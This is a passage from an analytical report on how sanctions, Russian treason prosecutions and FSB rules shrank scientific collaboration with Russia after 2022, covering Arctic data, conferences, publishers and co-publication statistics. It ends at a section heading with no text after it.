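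Western governments argue that any further easing would be a concession to Russia and would help to normalise relations with it. That argument is harder to sustain when the same governments meet Russia elsewhere. Ten parties, including Russia, have met in person every year under the central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement, which came into force in 2021. Russian officials also routinely get visas for meetings of United Nations agencies. Balton and Haig therefore propose that each working group meet in person at least once during Denmark's chairship, if necessary alongside another body's meeting. The West may treat the Council more strictly because the Council, unlike the fisheries agreement, had become a symbol of good relations with Russia.

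### How much Arctic data the West lost

The northern permafrost, most of it in Russia, holds an estimated 1.5 trillion tonnes of organic carbon, about twice as much as the atmosphere. As it thaws, it releases some of that carbon as carbon dioxide and methane. Satellites can track changes at the surface but not below it, so scientists need instruments on the ground.

*Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change* (López-Blanco, Topp-Jørgensen and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much the loss of Russian field stations would distort the scientific view of Arctic change. The study used INTERACT, the largest network of research stations in the far north, which has EU funding and is separate from the Arctic Council. It covered 60 stations above 59° north, 17 of them in Russia.

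The stations do not all measure the same things in the same way, so the team used eight climate models to estimate the conditions at each site. For eight variables, such as temperature and soil carbon, they compared the spread of conditions at the stations with the spread across all Arctic land outside the Greenland ice sheet. They did this first with all the stations and then without the Russian ones.

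Their measure, D, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 50 percent of Arctic land is colder than some temperature but only 30 percent of the stations are, the gap at that temperature is 0.2. D ranges from 0, when the stations match the region perfectly, to 1, when the two do not overlap at all. For scale, the team also calculated D between the Arctic of 2016–2020 and the Arctic projected for 2096–2100 under very high emissions.

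| Variable | Median, whole Arctic | Median, all 60 stations | Median, 43 stations outside Russia | D with Russia | D without Russia | D from projected change by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | −7.7 °C | −5.3 °C | −4.6 °C | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Yearly precipitation | 490 mm | 588 mm | 625 mm | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Carbon in vegetation (kg per m²) | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
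| Carbon in soil (kg per m²) | 9.5 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

Without the Russian stations, the match got worse for all eight variables. The problem is clearest for vegetation, because the network loses about half its stations in the northern forest zone and no longer covers the Siberian taiga. Plants at the median station outside Russia hold less than a third as much carbon as plants at the median Arctic location.

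The study claims that, for precipitation and vegetation, losing the Russian stations increased the bias by about as much as almost 80 years of climate change would shift conditions. Its own averages support a weaker claim. The total bias without Russia is about that large, but much of it existed before the war because the stations were already in the warmer and wetter parts of the Arctic. Removing the Russian stations added bias equal to about a quarter of the projected shift for precipitation and two-fifths for vegetation. The calculation also assumes that no data from Russian stations reach the outside world, so it estimates a potential bias rather than counting missing measurements.

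Schuur, Pallandt and Göckede (2024), in *Russian collaboration loss risks permafrost carbon emissions network*, asked whether the West could build towers elsewhere to make up for the loss of Russian sites that measure how much carbon dioxide and methane the land absorbs and releases. By their measure, the full network captured 55 percent of the variety of Arctic ecosystems, and removing its 27 Russian sites cut that to 36 percent. Building 27 sites in North America, chosen to resemble the lost ones, would raise it only to 43 percent. Building more there would not close the gap, because some Russian permafrost landscapes have no North American equivalent.

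The overall growth of the data is only partly reassuring, because a larger collection can still represent Siberia badly. *ABCFlux v2* (Virkkala, Wargowsky and colleagues, 2026) brings together carbon measurements from 1,024 Arctic and northern forest sites, with records up to 2024, and has 160 percent more monthly records of carbon dioxide on land than its predecessor.

Two of the three scientists who made the tower calculation work at the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry, whose funding freeze affected the Northeast Science Station on the Kolyma. Dozens of foreign researchers had visited the station each year since 2000. In April 2022 a Max Planck spokesperson told Dickie and Afanasieva that Russian colleagues were trying to keep it running. The Max Planck Society expected a break in measurements, but that forecast does not establish how large any gap became. An American project to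 improve Russian monitoring also stopped before sending its instruments to Russia.

Evidence of lost fieldwork is firmer from Yakutsk, where the Melnikov Permafrost Institute cut its 2022 field season by about half. Its deputy director, Alexander Fedorov, told The World (2022) that this was partly because so much foreign funding had disappeared. His staff turned to work they could do in an office, such as computer modelling. Dmitry Streletskiy, a Russian geographer at George Washington University, said in early 2024 that people elsewhere in Russia were still collecting data but not sharing them.

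If ties are repaired, Russian institutes could still hand over readings they have withheld, but not readings that nobody took. The Council can do only part of this repair. Balton and Haig say it was the best route to Russian climate data before the war, and its video meetings may help experts ask for such data again, but the meetings do not restore a German institute's payments to a Siberian station.

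### Did the pause save the Council?

The pause arguably preserved the Council, because it kept the rules, secretariat and working groups in place until Norway could find a way back. The seven other states could have left and set up a forum without Russia, but it would have covered only about half of the Arctic's land. They could also have carried on under a Russian chair, but that would have been very hard to defend at home in the weeks after the invasion. The 41 projects of 2025 are the best evidence that the pause worked, because all eight states had to approve them. In the anniversary podcast that Ophaug describes, Mary Simon, the Canadian who helped to found the Council, says its relevance has changed but "has not diminished".

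The opposite view is that the Council survives mainly in name. *Семь бед, один совет* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant for the Council's thirtieth anniversary, recalled that people had once called the Council the "shadow government of the Arctic" and judged that much of its activity was now frozen. It added that the world was less and less inclined to see the Council as having a special right to manage the region. Western policy is moving in a similar direction. The European Commission's *Europe's Northern Neighbourhood* (2026), the EU's new Arctic strategy, calls multilateral cooperation indispensable but no longer enough as the sole foundation of EU policy, and proposes closer ties with "like-minded" Arctic countries.

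Russian and Western experts do meet through the Council and have agreed on new work. The Council has approved 41 projects, but its own officials report slow progress on them. The pause only partly explains why the Council survived. The consensus rule also made it impossible to expel Russia, Norway found a form of contact that both sides could accept, and Moscow chose to stay, although it withdrew from cooperation in the Barents region.

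The current work plans end in 2027, when Sweden is due to take over the chair. Sweden, which joined NATO in 2024, will need Russia's consent for the next set of projects.

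## Payments, travel, journals and prosecutions: how contact between individuals shrank

Most Western rules targeted institutions, so a Russian scientist could still legally email a Western colleague, write a paper with them or meet them at a conference. Such contact shrank anyway because of actions on both sides, including Western sanctions on Russian banks and Russian treason trials.

### How far conference participation fell

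The best figures come from Science|Business' *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites* (2023), which counted published conference papers with at least one author based in Russia, rather than attendance. There were about 35,000 in 2021, about 20,000 in 2022 and 10,597 in 2023 up to mid-November. The Russian share of all conference papers also fell by 40 percent in 2022, so a general decline in conferences cannot explain the drop.

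The 2023 figure covers an incomplete year, and the count excludes emigrants once they list a foreign address. The British Institute of Physics' conference series also accounts for about a third of the fall in 2022. Russian authors published nearly 6,000 papers in it in 2021, 1,023 in 2022 and 106 in the part of 2023 covered. Such series print the proceedings of whole conferences, including some held in Russia, and the institute's publishing arm stopped working with Russian organisations in March 2022. Part of the fall is therefore probably due to Russian organisers losing a publisher rather than Russian scientists attending fewer meetings abroad.

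Russian attendance at conferences also seems to have collapsed. Andrey Kalinichev, a Russian-born research director at a French technology university, used to see a dozen or two Russians at conferences. By 2023 he saw one or two, or none.

### Fees, flights and visas

Visa and Mastercard left Russia, and most Russian banks came under sanctions, according to *Free Fall of Russian Science* in the Ukrainian outlet ZN.UA. Dmitry Kazakov, a physicist in Dubna, writes in *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* that, as a result, Russian bank cards don't work abroad and participants cannot pay conference fees online or by transfer from a Russian bank.

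Direct flights to Europe and the United States also stopped. Travellers have to change planes in places such as Istanbul or the Gulf. Kazakov says this at least doubles the cost, and a scientist in Russia told Science|Business that it can triple it. Many consulates closed or cut their staff, so visa applicants need to start months ahead. DW's *Reports* (2024) covered accounts of emigrant Russian physicists whom the United States refused to admit, two years after the White House launched a campaign to attract Russian scientists.

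Some conference organisers would not let participants name a Russian institute as their employer. In July 2022 the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics let scientists who did not actively support the war register under the union's name instead. But Kazakov reports that the Russian authorities that pay for such trips do not accept this affiliation.

Travel to Russia also declined. Aaron Retish, who teaches Russian history at Wayne State University, told Times Higher Education that most Western scholars have almost no access to archives and libraries in Russia (*Locked out of archives, scholars forced to study Russia from afar*).

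### The 2022 mathematics congress

The International Congress of Mathematicians, held every four years, drew 10,506 people to Rio de Janeiro in 2018 (Scientific American, 2022) and was due to open in St Petersburg in July 2022. On the day of the invasion, the London Mathematical Society announced that Britain would no longer send delegates and urged the International Mathematical Union not to hold the congress in Russia (*LMS Statement*, 2022).

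The International Mathematical Union's executive committee happened to be meeting that week. By 26 February it had decided to hold the congress online, free of charge and on the original dates, with a host outside Russia, according to the *Decision of the Executive Committee of the IMU*. The union's assembly moved to Helsinki. A day later the committee ruled out any Russian government money and any role for the government's representatives.

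Individual Russians could still take part without a visa, flight or bank transfer. The union therefore distinguished between the state and its scientists more clearly than most funders did. But Russian mathematicians and their students lost the chance to meet thousands of foreign colleagues in Russia.

Other meetings stayed in Russia. Kazakov says that scientists from the sanctioning countries boycott them and that some Western authorities discourage or forbid even joining by video. Scientists from China, India and Egypt still attend.

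### Journals and databases

On 31 March 2022 Elsevier, Springer Nature and other large publishers stopped selling to Russian research organisations. Clarivate, which owns the Web of Science citation database, had already decided to close its Russian office. Alexey Khokhlov, vice-president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, said the publishers' decision would put 97 percent of scientific information out of reach, TASS reported. The science ministry later put the figure at 97.5 percent, according to The Moscow Times' *Alienated From West, Russia's Scientists Grapple With Working in Isolation* (2024).

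Khokhlov was talking about legal access. T-invariant's *Black mark in the “white list”* (2024) explains that Russians went on reading foreign papers through pirate libraries such as Sci-Hub. Such figures therefore greatly overstate how much they could no longer read.

Most journals kept publishing Russian scientists, although Ukrainian scientists asked editors to refuse Russian manuscripts. Science|Business found only one journal that had openly banned authors with Russian affiliations. Payment was a more common obstacle. Many journals charge authors a fee to make a paper free to read, and authors who cannot transfer the fee have to publish behind a paywall, where fewer colleagues will see their work.

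Russian authors who could pay Elsevier's open-access fees risked prosecution for treason. Elsevier announced that it would use their fees to support Ukraine, and Russian courts can treat financial help to Ukraine as treason, which carries 12 years to life in prison. In July 2024 Russian officials removed 480 Elsevier journals from the "white list" of titles that count in grant reports. They restored the journals five days later with a warning not to pay for open access. In August the science ministry advised researchers not to submit papers to Elsevier or similar foreign publishers, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024). In September St Petersburg State University told its staff to avoid paid open access in 1,893 Elsevier journals.

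The warnings had little immediate effect. A scientist in Russia quoted in T-invariant's *First Student* (2024) said that nobody had yet been charged over such a payment and that the number of Russian papers in Elsevier journals had not fallen.

### Export-control lists

Once a government puts an institution on an export-control list, suppliers need a licence to send it controlled goods or technology, and officials usually refuse. On 30 September 2022 the US Commerce Department listed 57 organisations, bringing the total since the invasion to 392, according to its export-control bureau, BIS (2022). They included the Kurchatov Institute, the Lebedev Physical Institute in Moscow and the Rzhanov Institute of Semiconductor Physics in Siberia. In the Federal Register (2022), the department accused these institutes of acquiring American goods to support the Russian military and of developing quantum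 computing.

Listing an institute does not forbid conversation with its staff, and American export rules exempt published research. But unpublished technical data can count as controlled technology, so an American who emails a design to a colleague at the Lebedev Institute may need a licence. Many people are more cautious than the law requires. The Russian geneticist Pavel Volchkov said that some journals turn away papers from sanctioned institutes even though no law directly forbids publishing them, because the rules are ambiguous and editors don't want trouble.

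The United States has since made some of this caution official. The US Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, published in July 2026, comes with a ban on funding fundamental research that involves a listed institution. It also warns that working with an individual from such an institution may harm a researcher's chances of federal funding. The 33 Russian entries go well beyond weapons research and include a marine biology centre. The document also names Project 5-100, which had paid for Russian universities' foreign exchanges, as a recruitment programme that threatens national security. The department then announced that it had ordered certain American universities to audit their foreign collaborations, end problematic ones and report back by 31 August.

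### Employers who avoid Russian applicants

Scientists who leave Russia can still be shut out. T-invariant's *The Passport Black Mark* describes employers and universities that now avoid Russian-born experimental physicists in dual-use fields. It attributes this to an expansion of EU export controls in September 2025 and says that institutions find it easier to exclude all Russians than to check each one.

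Nikita Asmedianov left Siberia four days after Putin announced mobilisation in September 2022. He began a doctorate at the Technion in Israel and published 14 papers there. A French fusion startup offered him a job, but France refused him a visa, saying he posed a risk to its people. By his account, the startup then withdrew its offers to him and another Russian physicist and dismissed the Russians it already employed. The other physicist found work in the United Arab Emirates, and Asmedianov has interviews in China.

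This is one man's account, and he specialises in electrical explosions, so French officials may have worried about his skills as well as his nationality. The University of Bonn in Germany barred 65 Russian master's students from an entire track in communication management, which is harder to explain by individual skills. Such policies push people who fled the war toward countries outside the sanctions, and their expertise can go with them.

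### What Russia stopped rewarding

Russian policy also gave researchers less reason to seek foreign contact. In March 2022 the science ministry said it would no longer use journal publications as a benchmark for scientists' work, according to *Russian scientists*, an AP report in The Christian Science Monitor. It also stopped counting conference participation. The old system had relied mainly on Web of Science and Scopus, so Russia would have had to change it anyway once those databases withdrew.

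The change discouraged foreign publishing less than it first seemed to. Of the 29,074 journals on the white list in late 2024, 28,045 came out abroad in languages other than Russian. Dmitry Dubrovsky, a historian who used to teach at St Petersburg State University, said institutions still demanded papers in good international journals. The change probably mattered more for conferences, because researchers lost credit for attending just as the cost of the trip doubled or tripled.

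### Treason cases

Russian prosecutors have also treated ordinary scientific work with foreigners as treason. The best-documented cases involve 11 physicists, most of them specialists in hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound). T-invariant's *The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit* (2026) covers their arrests and sentences.

| Scientist | Arrested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Lapygin | May 2015 | 7 years, paroled in 2020 |
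| Viktor Kudryavtsev | July 2018 | Died in 2021 before trial |
| Roman Kovalev | June 2019 | 7 years, released with terminal cancer in April 2022 and died two weeks later |
| Anatoly Gubanov | December 2020 | 12 years |
| Valery Golubkin | April 2021 | 12 years |
| Alexander Kuranov | August 2021 | 7 years after testifying against colleagues |
| Anatoly Maslov | June 2022 | 14 years |
| Dmitry Kolker | June 2022 | Taken from hospital with advanced cancer, died within days |
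| Alexander Shiplyuk | August 2022 | 15 years |
| Valery Zvegintsev | April 2023 | 12.5 years at the age of 82 |
| Vladislav Galkin | 2023 | 12.5 years |

The known accusations concern routine work. Golubkin's lawyer said the case against him rested on publicly available reports for a project with a European institute, according to The Insider. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Scientists in Russia*, investigators accused Kolker over a lecture he gave to Chinese students with an officer of the Federal Security Service (FSB) present. The case against Zvegintsev and Galkin concerned a paper on air intakes published in an Iranian journal. Two expert reviews had cleared the paper before publication, according to *In Russia, Developers of Hypersonic Missiles Convicted of Treason*, from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi. Shiplyuk said that everything he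 had shared was already online. The courts heard such cases behind closed doors, so outsiders cannot tell whether prosecutors had stronger evidence.

The FSB arrested six of the 11 before the full-scale invasion, so the prosecutions did not begin as a response to Western sanctions. But sentences have become much longer. Before the invasion, courts sentenced Lapygin and Kovalev to seven years each. Everyone sentenced since then, except Kuranov, has received at least 12.

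Maslov, Shiplyuk and Zvegintsev had all worked at the same institute in Novosibirsk. After Zvegintsev's arrest, its staff wrote in an open letter that they no longer knew how to do their jobs, because the state required them to publish and any paper could now lead to a treason charge. Young researchers in the city asked the local FSB what was safe and, according to T-invariant, were told roughly, "Just work well and don't do anything bad." A source at the institute knew of three young colleagues who had left after the arrests.

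Scientists disagree about how far this fear has spread. Andrei Gudkov, a Moscow-born cancer researcher in New York state, told Science|Business that some former colleagues were afraid to take his calls, although cancer research is hardly secret. A scientist in Russia told the same outlet that fear of treason charges was "not an important factor". Several of the five researchers interviewed for FRF Think Tank's *Their Minds Only Work Backward in Time* saw no mass persecution and said conditions for civilian research had not fundamentally changed. All five still work in Russia, so the interviews leave out anyone who lost a job or fled.

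### FSB approval for joint research

Newer rules give the FSB a formal say over civilian research with foreigners. Putin signed the underlying law in June 2025, and the president of the Russian Academy of Sciences endorsed it, according to T-invariant's *Research Troops* (2025). State-funded institutes and universities have had to clear joint projects in certain fields with the FSB since April 2026, and all other research organisations must do so from September 2028. Russian Life's *Research under Surveillance* (2025) reports that officials may take up to 70 days to review each request.

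The approval rules cover only research projects in fields on a government list, although Russian Life says that researchers need approval for "any international contact". That list did not yet exist in December 2025, as the lawyers Thotahewage and Tarasenko pointed out in *Scientific Activities Involving Foreign Counterparties Will Be Subject to Coordination* (2025). Since 1 September 2026, separate rules have regulated the transfer of human genetic data abroad, and many scientists fear that they will obstruct publication and even lead to prosecutions, according to T-invariant's *They Came for the Geneticists?* (2026).

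### Anti-war scientists and emigration

About 9,000 Russian scientists eventually signed the open letter against the invasion. DW reports that the security services then targeted signatories and that many decided it was best to leave. FRF Think Tank writes that criminal charges and police pressure forced many public opponents of the war out of the country. Neither source gives a number, so the share of signatories who lost their jobs or faced charges is unclear.

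Estimates of how many academics have left Russia vary widely. By August 2023, Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, had counted more than 270. Kalinichev thought the true number might be up to ten times higher, and the science journalist Alexandra Borissova Saleh guessed at thousands, "if not dozens of thousands".

The best estimate of the emigration rate comes from Lovakov (2025), whose work Ding cites. Lovakov used publication records and found that Russia was losing about 0.8 percent of its active researchers a year, net of arrivals. These records show a move only when someone publishes from a new address, so they register emigration late and miss doctoral students who have not yet published and scientists who quit research after leaving.

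Ding also tracked the addresses on papers but used a stricter rule, counting researchers as having left Russia only if all their papers from 2014 onward list foreign institutions. Taken literally, this rule excludes anyone who published from Moscow in 2018 and fled in 2022, so it is poorly suited to measuring the wartime exodus.

Emigration does not necessarily end contact. A physicist who moves from Novosibirsk to Germany can meet Western colleagues more easily than before.

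### Which side's measures did more

Western measures probably did more than Russian ones to reduce travel and meetings for most civilian researchers in the first two years. Payments, flights and publishers' services disappeared within weeks of the invasion, and conference papers fell sharply the same year. The scientist in Russia who played down the fear of treason charges named travel costs and visas as the main reasons for lower attendance. The timing of the decline is not conclusive, because Russia also stopped rewarding conference participation in 2022 and arrested three of the hypersonics researchers that summer.

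A comparison with China also suggests that fear of prosecution was not the main cause of the decline. Russian investigators have treated contact with China as treason, as in the cases of Maslov and Kolker, yet Russia's joint papers with China kept growing in 2022 while those with the United States and Germany fell sharply. The comparison is limited because the Russian government encourages ties with China and portrays the West as an enemy, so researchers may be more afraid of contact with Western colleagues than with Chinese ones.

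In hypersonics, Russian measures almost certainly did more than Western ones to reduce contact. High fares and visa delays make contact harder, but the risk of a 15-year prison sentence can stop it altogether. The FSB approval rules could extend Russian control to many more fields, depending on what the government puts on its list.

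## What publication data show

Nobody keeps a record of emails, visits or phone calls between scientists, so the best measure of how far contact with Russia shrank is the number of papers Russians write with foreigners. Joint papers with the West had been declining for years before the invasion and fell faster after it, but a good deal of collaboration remained. The published figures differ widely, mostly because they measure different things.

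### How researchers count joint papers

Databases such as Scopus and OpenAlex, a free index of the world's research, identify co-publications by the authors' addresses, not their nationalities. If a Russian physicist moves to Berlin and keeps writing with old colleagues in Moscow, their new papers count as Russian-German, so emigration can raise the number of co-publications even as other contact shrinks.

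Most studies count a paper once for every partner country, so a physics paper with authors in Russia and 39 other countries counts as 39 Russian collaborations. Researchers therefore often separate bilateral papers, which have authors in exactly two countries, from multilateral papers, which have authors in three or more. Bilateral papers are better evidence that two groups chose to work together.

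These counts also lag behind collaboration itself. Ding notes that a finished project commonly takes several months, and sometimes more than a year, to appear in a database, and the research itself takes time. After the annexation of Crimea in 2014, the number of papers written only by Ukrainians and Russians did not dip until 2016, and then only slightly, according to *War and Peace*. The figures for 2023 therefore probably understate the eventual loss.

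### Collaboration rate and relative intensity

The simplest measure is the collaboration rate, the share of a country's papers with a co-author from a given partner country. Some studies divide by all of the country's papers and others only by those with a foreign co-author, which gives a much higher percentage.

The relative intensity of collaboration (RIC) adjusts for the size of the countries. For countries X and Y, the formula is:

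RIC = (C_XY / C_X) ÷ ((C_Y − C_XY) / (T − C_X))

Here C_XY is the number of papers that X and Y wrote together, C_X and C_Y are each country's total papers, and T is the number of papers in the network. The first fraction is Y's share of X's papers. The second is Y's share of the papers X did not work on. A result of 1 means X works with Y as often as everyone else does.

Suppose a network has 10,000 international papers. Germany contributed to 2,000 of them, Russia to 500, and both countries to 150. Russia's share of German papers is 150 out of 2,000, or 7.5 percent. Its share of the other 8,000 papers is 350, or about 4.4 percent. The RIC is 7.5 divided by 4.4, or about 1.7, so Germany works with Russia about 1.7 times as often as other countries do.

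If Russia loses half its joint papers with every country, and other papers replace them so that the totals stay the same, Russia's share of German papers falls to 3.75 percent and its share of the others to about 2.2 percent. The RIC is still 1.7. The measure can detect one country reducing its collaboration with Russia, but it can miss many countries doing so together, which is roughly what happened in 2022.

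This explains an apparent contradiction in *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?*, an opinion piece in Times Higher Education. The data company Clarivate had found that the share of Russian research with American co-authors fell from 10.1 to 6.7 percent, and the share with German co-authors from 10 to 5.4 percent. The piece argues in response that relative intensity was stable with the United States and only slightly lower with Germany. Both findings can be true, but stable intensity is weak evidence against a decline in collaboration, since Clarivate's figures show that American co-authors had become much rarer on Russian papers.

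Engels and Rousseau (2025) later found a clearer break with Germany. They calculated relative intensity from 1995 to 2024, separately for bilateral and multilateral papers. Bilateral intensity fell rapidly with Germany, Bulgaria and Ukraine, while multilateral intensity mostly declined more gradually. One likely reason is that a large consortium can continue after two of its members stop working together directly.

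### The decline before and after the invasion

Ding's June 2026 study is the most detailed. It draws on about 1.5 million OpenAlex papers published between 2000 and 2023 by some 890,000 researchers with Russian addresses. It excludes papers with more than 100 authors so that a few huge physics projects do not dominate the results.

Ding classified researchers who had published from Russia before 2014 and published again in 2014 or later. Those who listed only Russian institutions from 2014 onward count as having stayed. This group excludes anyone who later moved abroad, even in the years before they left, so a fall in its Western collaboration cannot simply reflect the departure of its best-connected members. It also excludes younger scientists who first published after 2013 and anyone who held a second post abroad, so it consists of established researchers with relatively weak institutional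 links to other countries.

Among those who stayed, Western and Northern Europe's share of international collaboration fell from 40.65 percent in 2013 to 34.99 percent in 2021, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. After the invasion it fell faster, by 2.5 points a year, to 29.99 percent in 2023. North America's share had also been falling before the war, from 18.35 percent in 2013 to 13.26 percent in 2021.

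Ding also found that the number of joint papers with the United States, Germany, Britain, France and Italy fell between 2021 and 2023, so the fall in share cannot be explained only by Russians writing more papers with other regions. Three points in time are too few to date the change precisely, but the faster decline after 2021 is the best available evidence that the invasion and its consequences reduced joint work with Europe.

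Ding also used an interrupted time series model, which can test for a sudden break. It applied the model only to the number of researchers leaving Russia and Ukraine each year, not to their joint papers. In simplified notation, the model is:

Departures = β0 + β1·time + β2·jump2014 + β3·slope2014 + β4·jump2022 + β5·slope2022 + error

The paper draws a straight line through the early years, then lets the line jump and change slope in 2014 and again in 2022. For Russia, it found no significant jump in departures in 2014, but they then rose by about 700 more each year than before. In 2022, departures jumped by about 3,300, and the yearly rise increased by about another 2,900.

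The estimates for 2022 are weak. The data end in 2023, so the model estimated both a jump and a new slope from two observations, which it can always fit exactly. The coefficients also imply about 15,000 more departures in 2023 than the pre-2014 trend would give, while Ding's own count for that year is over 5,500. Departures probably increased, but these coefficients do not reliably show by how much. Ding cautions that none of the findings is definitive proof of cause and effect.

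### A study that could not see a break

*Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010–2024* (Hladchenko, 2026) seems to contradict Ding. Hladchenko concludes that collaboration with Russia was largely stable between 2021 and 2024, with a modest fall in physics and small rises in medicine and the social sciences. The study covers six fields in nine of the EU-14, the countries that joined the EU before 2004, excluding Britain. The nine include Germany, France and Italy. Over the longer period, Russia's share of their multilateral physics and astronomy papers did fall, from 24.3 percent in 2010 to 14.8 percent in 2024.

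Hladchenko defines the collaboration rate as a share of all a country's papers, but the published percentages must be shares of bilateral papers and of multilateral papers, calculated separately. For Austrian medicine in 2024, the study reports collaboration rates with other EU-14 countries of 53.1 percent for bilateral papers and 84.7 percent for multilateral papers. No paper can be both, so if these were shares of all papers, they would add up to 138 percent of Austria's output. Russia's 14.8 percent is therefore its share of multilateral physics papers, and its share of all physics papers was smaller.

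The stability after 2021 comes from the statistical model. Hladchenko fitted a straight line through the years from 2010 to 2024 for each combination of field, partner and type of paper. A line from 24.3 percent in 2010 to 14.8 percent in 2024 falls by about 0.68 points a year, which gives 16.8 percent for 2021, close to the 16.9 percent the study reports. The reported fall from 2021 to 2024 is the last three years of that slope, and any other three years would show a similar fall. Unlike Ding's model, Hladchenko's has no terms that let the line jump or bend, so it could not have found a break in 2022, however large.

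The study's unsmoothed figures for 2024 are lower than the line, which suggests that something did change. In medicine, the line puts Russia's share of multilateral papers at 4.7 percent, but the actual figures for the nine countries average 3.4 percent, and the highest is 4.2 percent. In the social sciences and humanities, the line puts it at 3.2 percent, but the actual figures average 2.2 percent, and the highest is 2.9 percent.

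A general problem with recent data does not easily explain these shortfalls, because other figures were above the line. Bilateral medical papers with the United States averaged 17.5 percent, compared with 16.1 on the line, and bilateral engineering papers with China averaged 15.8 percent, compared with 14.8. Joint work with Russia had probably dropped below its earlier trend by 2024, as one would expect after a break in 2022, although figures for a single year cannot show when the drop began.

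This also weakens one of Hladchenko's interpretations. Hladchenko suggests, partly based on an apparent rise in medical collaboration from 4.2 to 4.7 percent, that individual researchers may have kept working with Russians after the EU expelled Russian public bodies from its programme. Some clearly did, since the 2024 figures are not zero, but the rise itself is probably a product of the straight line.

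### The shift towards China and Central Asia

In 2023 China overtook Germany and the United States to become Russia's most frequent partner in joint papers, according to Science|Business' *China becomes Russia's biggest collaborator after war decimates science ties*. In the mid-2000s, almost 9 percent of Russian papers had a German co-author, and about the same share had an American one. Both shares had more than halved by 2023.

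China became Russia's top partner on joint papers mainly because Russia's joint papers with the other leading countries fell. Russians and Chinese published 3,538 joint papers in 2022 and 3,280 in 2023, although Science|Business expected late additions to raise the 2023 figure by a few hundred. China's share still grew, because Russia published far fewer papers overall. "The ties with China aren't actually growing that much," said Andrey Kalinichev, the Russian-born research director in France. Joint papers with India, which had grown steadily since about 2000, also seemed to stall in 2023.

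In 2025 Science|Business reported that Russia's joint papers with Europe and the United States were still falling. The newspaper Vedomosti published the newest figures for China, from the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, in September 2026. According to Sputnik, Russians wrote 19,299 papers with foreign co-authors in Scopus-indexed journals in 2024, and 4,160 of them, or nearly 22 percent, had a Chinese co-author. That would be 18 percent more than in 2022, but the two counts may have used different data or methods. Collaboration with China may have started growing again after the pause in 2023.

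Ding's figures for researchers who stayed in Russia show a shift towards several regions, not only China. The share of East and Southeast Asia, mostly China, rose from 5.46 percent in 2013 to 12.62 percent in 2023. Over the same period, the share of West and Central Asia, including Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, rose from 2.36 to 6.60 percent, and that of a remaining group of mostly emerging scientific countries rose from 4.23 to 11.74 percent. Ding gives no 2021 figures for these regions, so it is unclear how much of each rise came after the invasion. The number of joint papers with China, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan did increase between 2021 and 2023.

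Even in 2023, these researchers had more than twice as many links with Western and Northern Europe as with East and Southeast Asia. China can still be Russia's largest single partner, because the European papers are spread across many countries.

Some of Russian researchers' shift towards China would have happened without a war, because China was publishing much more and researchers around the world were collaborating with it more. Between 2010 and 2024, China's share of the nine EU countries' bilateral engineering papers rose from 3.4 to 14.8 percent. Among researchers who stayed in Russia, China's share of collaboration in engineering rose by a similar amount, from 1.4 percent before 2014 to 12.9 percent after the invasion. The United States' share fell in Europe too, from 24.8 to 16.1 percent of bilateral medical papers.

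Relative intensity is the better measure here because it removes this worldwide trend. Engels and Rousseau found that Russia's bilateral intensity with China was also increasing rapidly, so Russia moved towards China faster than other countries did. Haupt, Lee and Houlette (2023) found in *Reluctant Collaborators* that joint papers between the two countries had already increased markedly from 2013 to 2022, but mostly in multilateral papers, which include at least one other country. Some of those other partners may have been Western.

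### Differences between fields

The change varied widely by field. The table shows Ding's figures for researchers who stayed in Russia, as shares of their international collaboration in each field, excluding collaborations with Ukraine.

| Field | Partner | Before 2014 | From 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials science | Germany | 18.6% | 10.5% |
| Materials science | China | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| Engineering | China | 1.4% | 12.9% |
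| Social sciences | United States | 24.7% | 12.0% |
| Social sciences | Countries outside the main partners | 37.5% | 64.4% |
| Physics and astronomy | United States | 17.0% | 14.6% |

In materials science, Germany's share had slipped only to 16.2 percent in 2014–2021, so most of its decline came after the invasion. Ding suggests that restrictions on high-tech equipment pushed Russian applied scientists towards other partners. In the social sciences, China's share reached only 7.5 percent, and most of the growth went to various smaller partners.

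The American share in physics and astronomy was the same after the invasion as from 2014 to 2021. Ding attributes this to the resilience of "Big Science", meaning fields that depend on large international facilities. That explanation is doubtful because the study left out papers with more than 100 authors, which such facilities typically produce. More than 2,300 of Russia's papers had over 1,000 authors. The unchanged share is better evidence that smaller groups of physicists and astronomers kept working together.

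Ding also compares Russian scientists who stayed with those who moved abroad. Those who moved did not shift towards China in any field, and their shares of collaboration with countries such as the United States and Germany held steady. Ding infers that barriers set up by states and institutions, rather than scientists' own preferences, drove most of the shift. This is plausible but hard to prove by comparing these groups. Many of the emigrants work alongside Western colleagues in Western institutions, and they may already have had stronger Western ties than those who stayed.

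### Computer science

Russia and the EU collaborated very little in computer science, the field closest to AI. Across the nine countries that Hladchenko studied, Russia's share of bilateral computer science papers in 2024 ranged from 0.2 percent in Belgium and Finland to 1.0 percent in Austria. Its share of multilateral papers ranged from 1.0 percent in the Netherlands to 2.8 percent in Belgium.

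China's share was larger, at 4.7 to 16.1 percent of bilateral papers and 11.1 to 20.7 percent of multilateral ones. On average, these countries' bilateral computer science papers involved China about 24 times as often as Russia.

This gap mainly reflects how little Russia publishes in the field. Relative intensity, which adjusts for that difference in size, ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 for bilateral papers with Russia and from 0.2 to 0.7 for those with China, so Europeans did not avoid Russian computer scientists more than Chinese ones. The figures cover only 2024, so they cannot show how much collaboration the field had lost since the invasion. The shares are also so low that a few research groups starting or stopping a project could noticeably change a small country's result.

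### What distorts the counts

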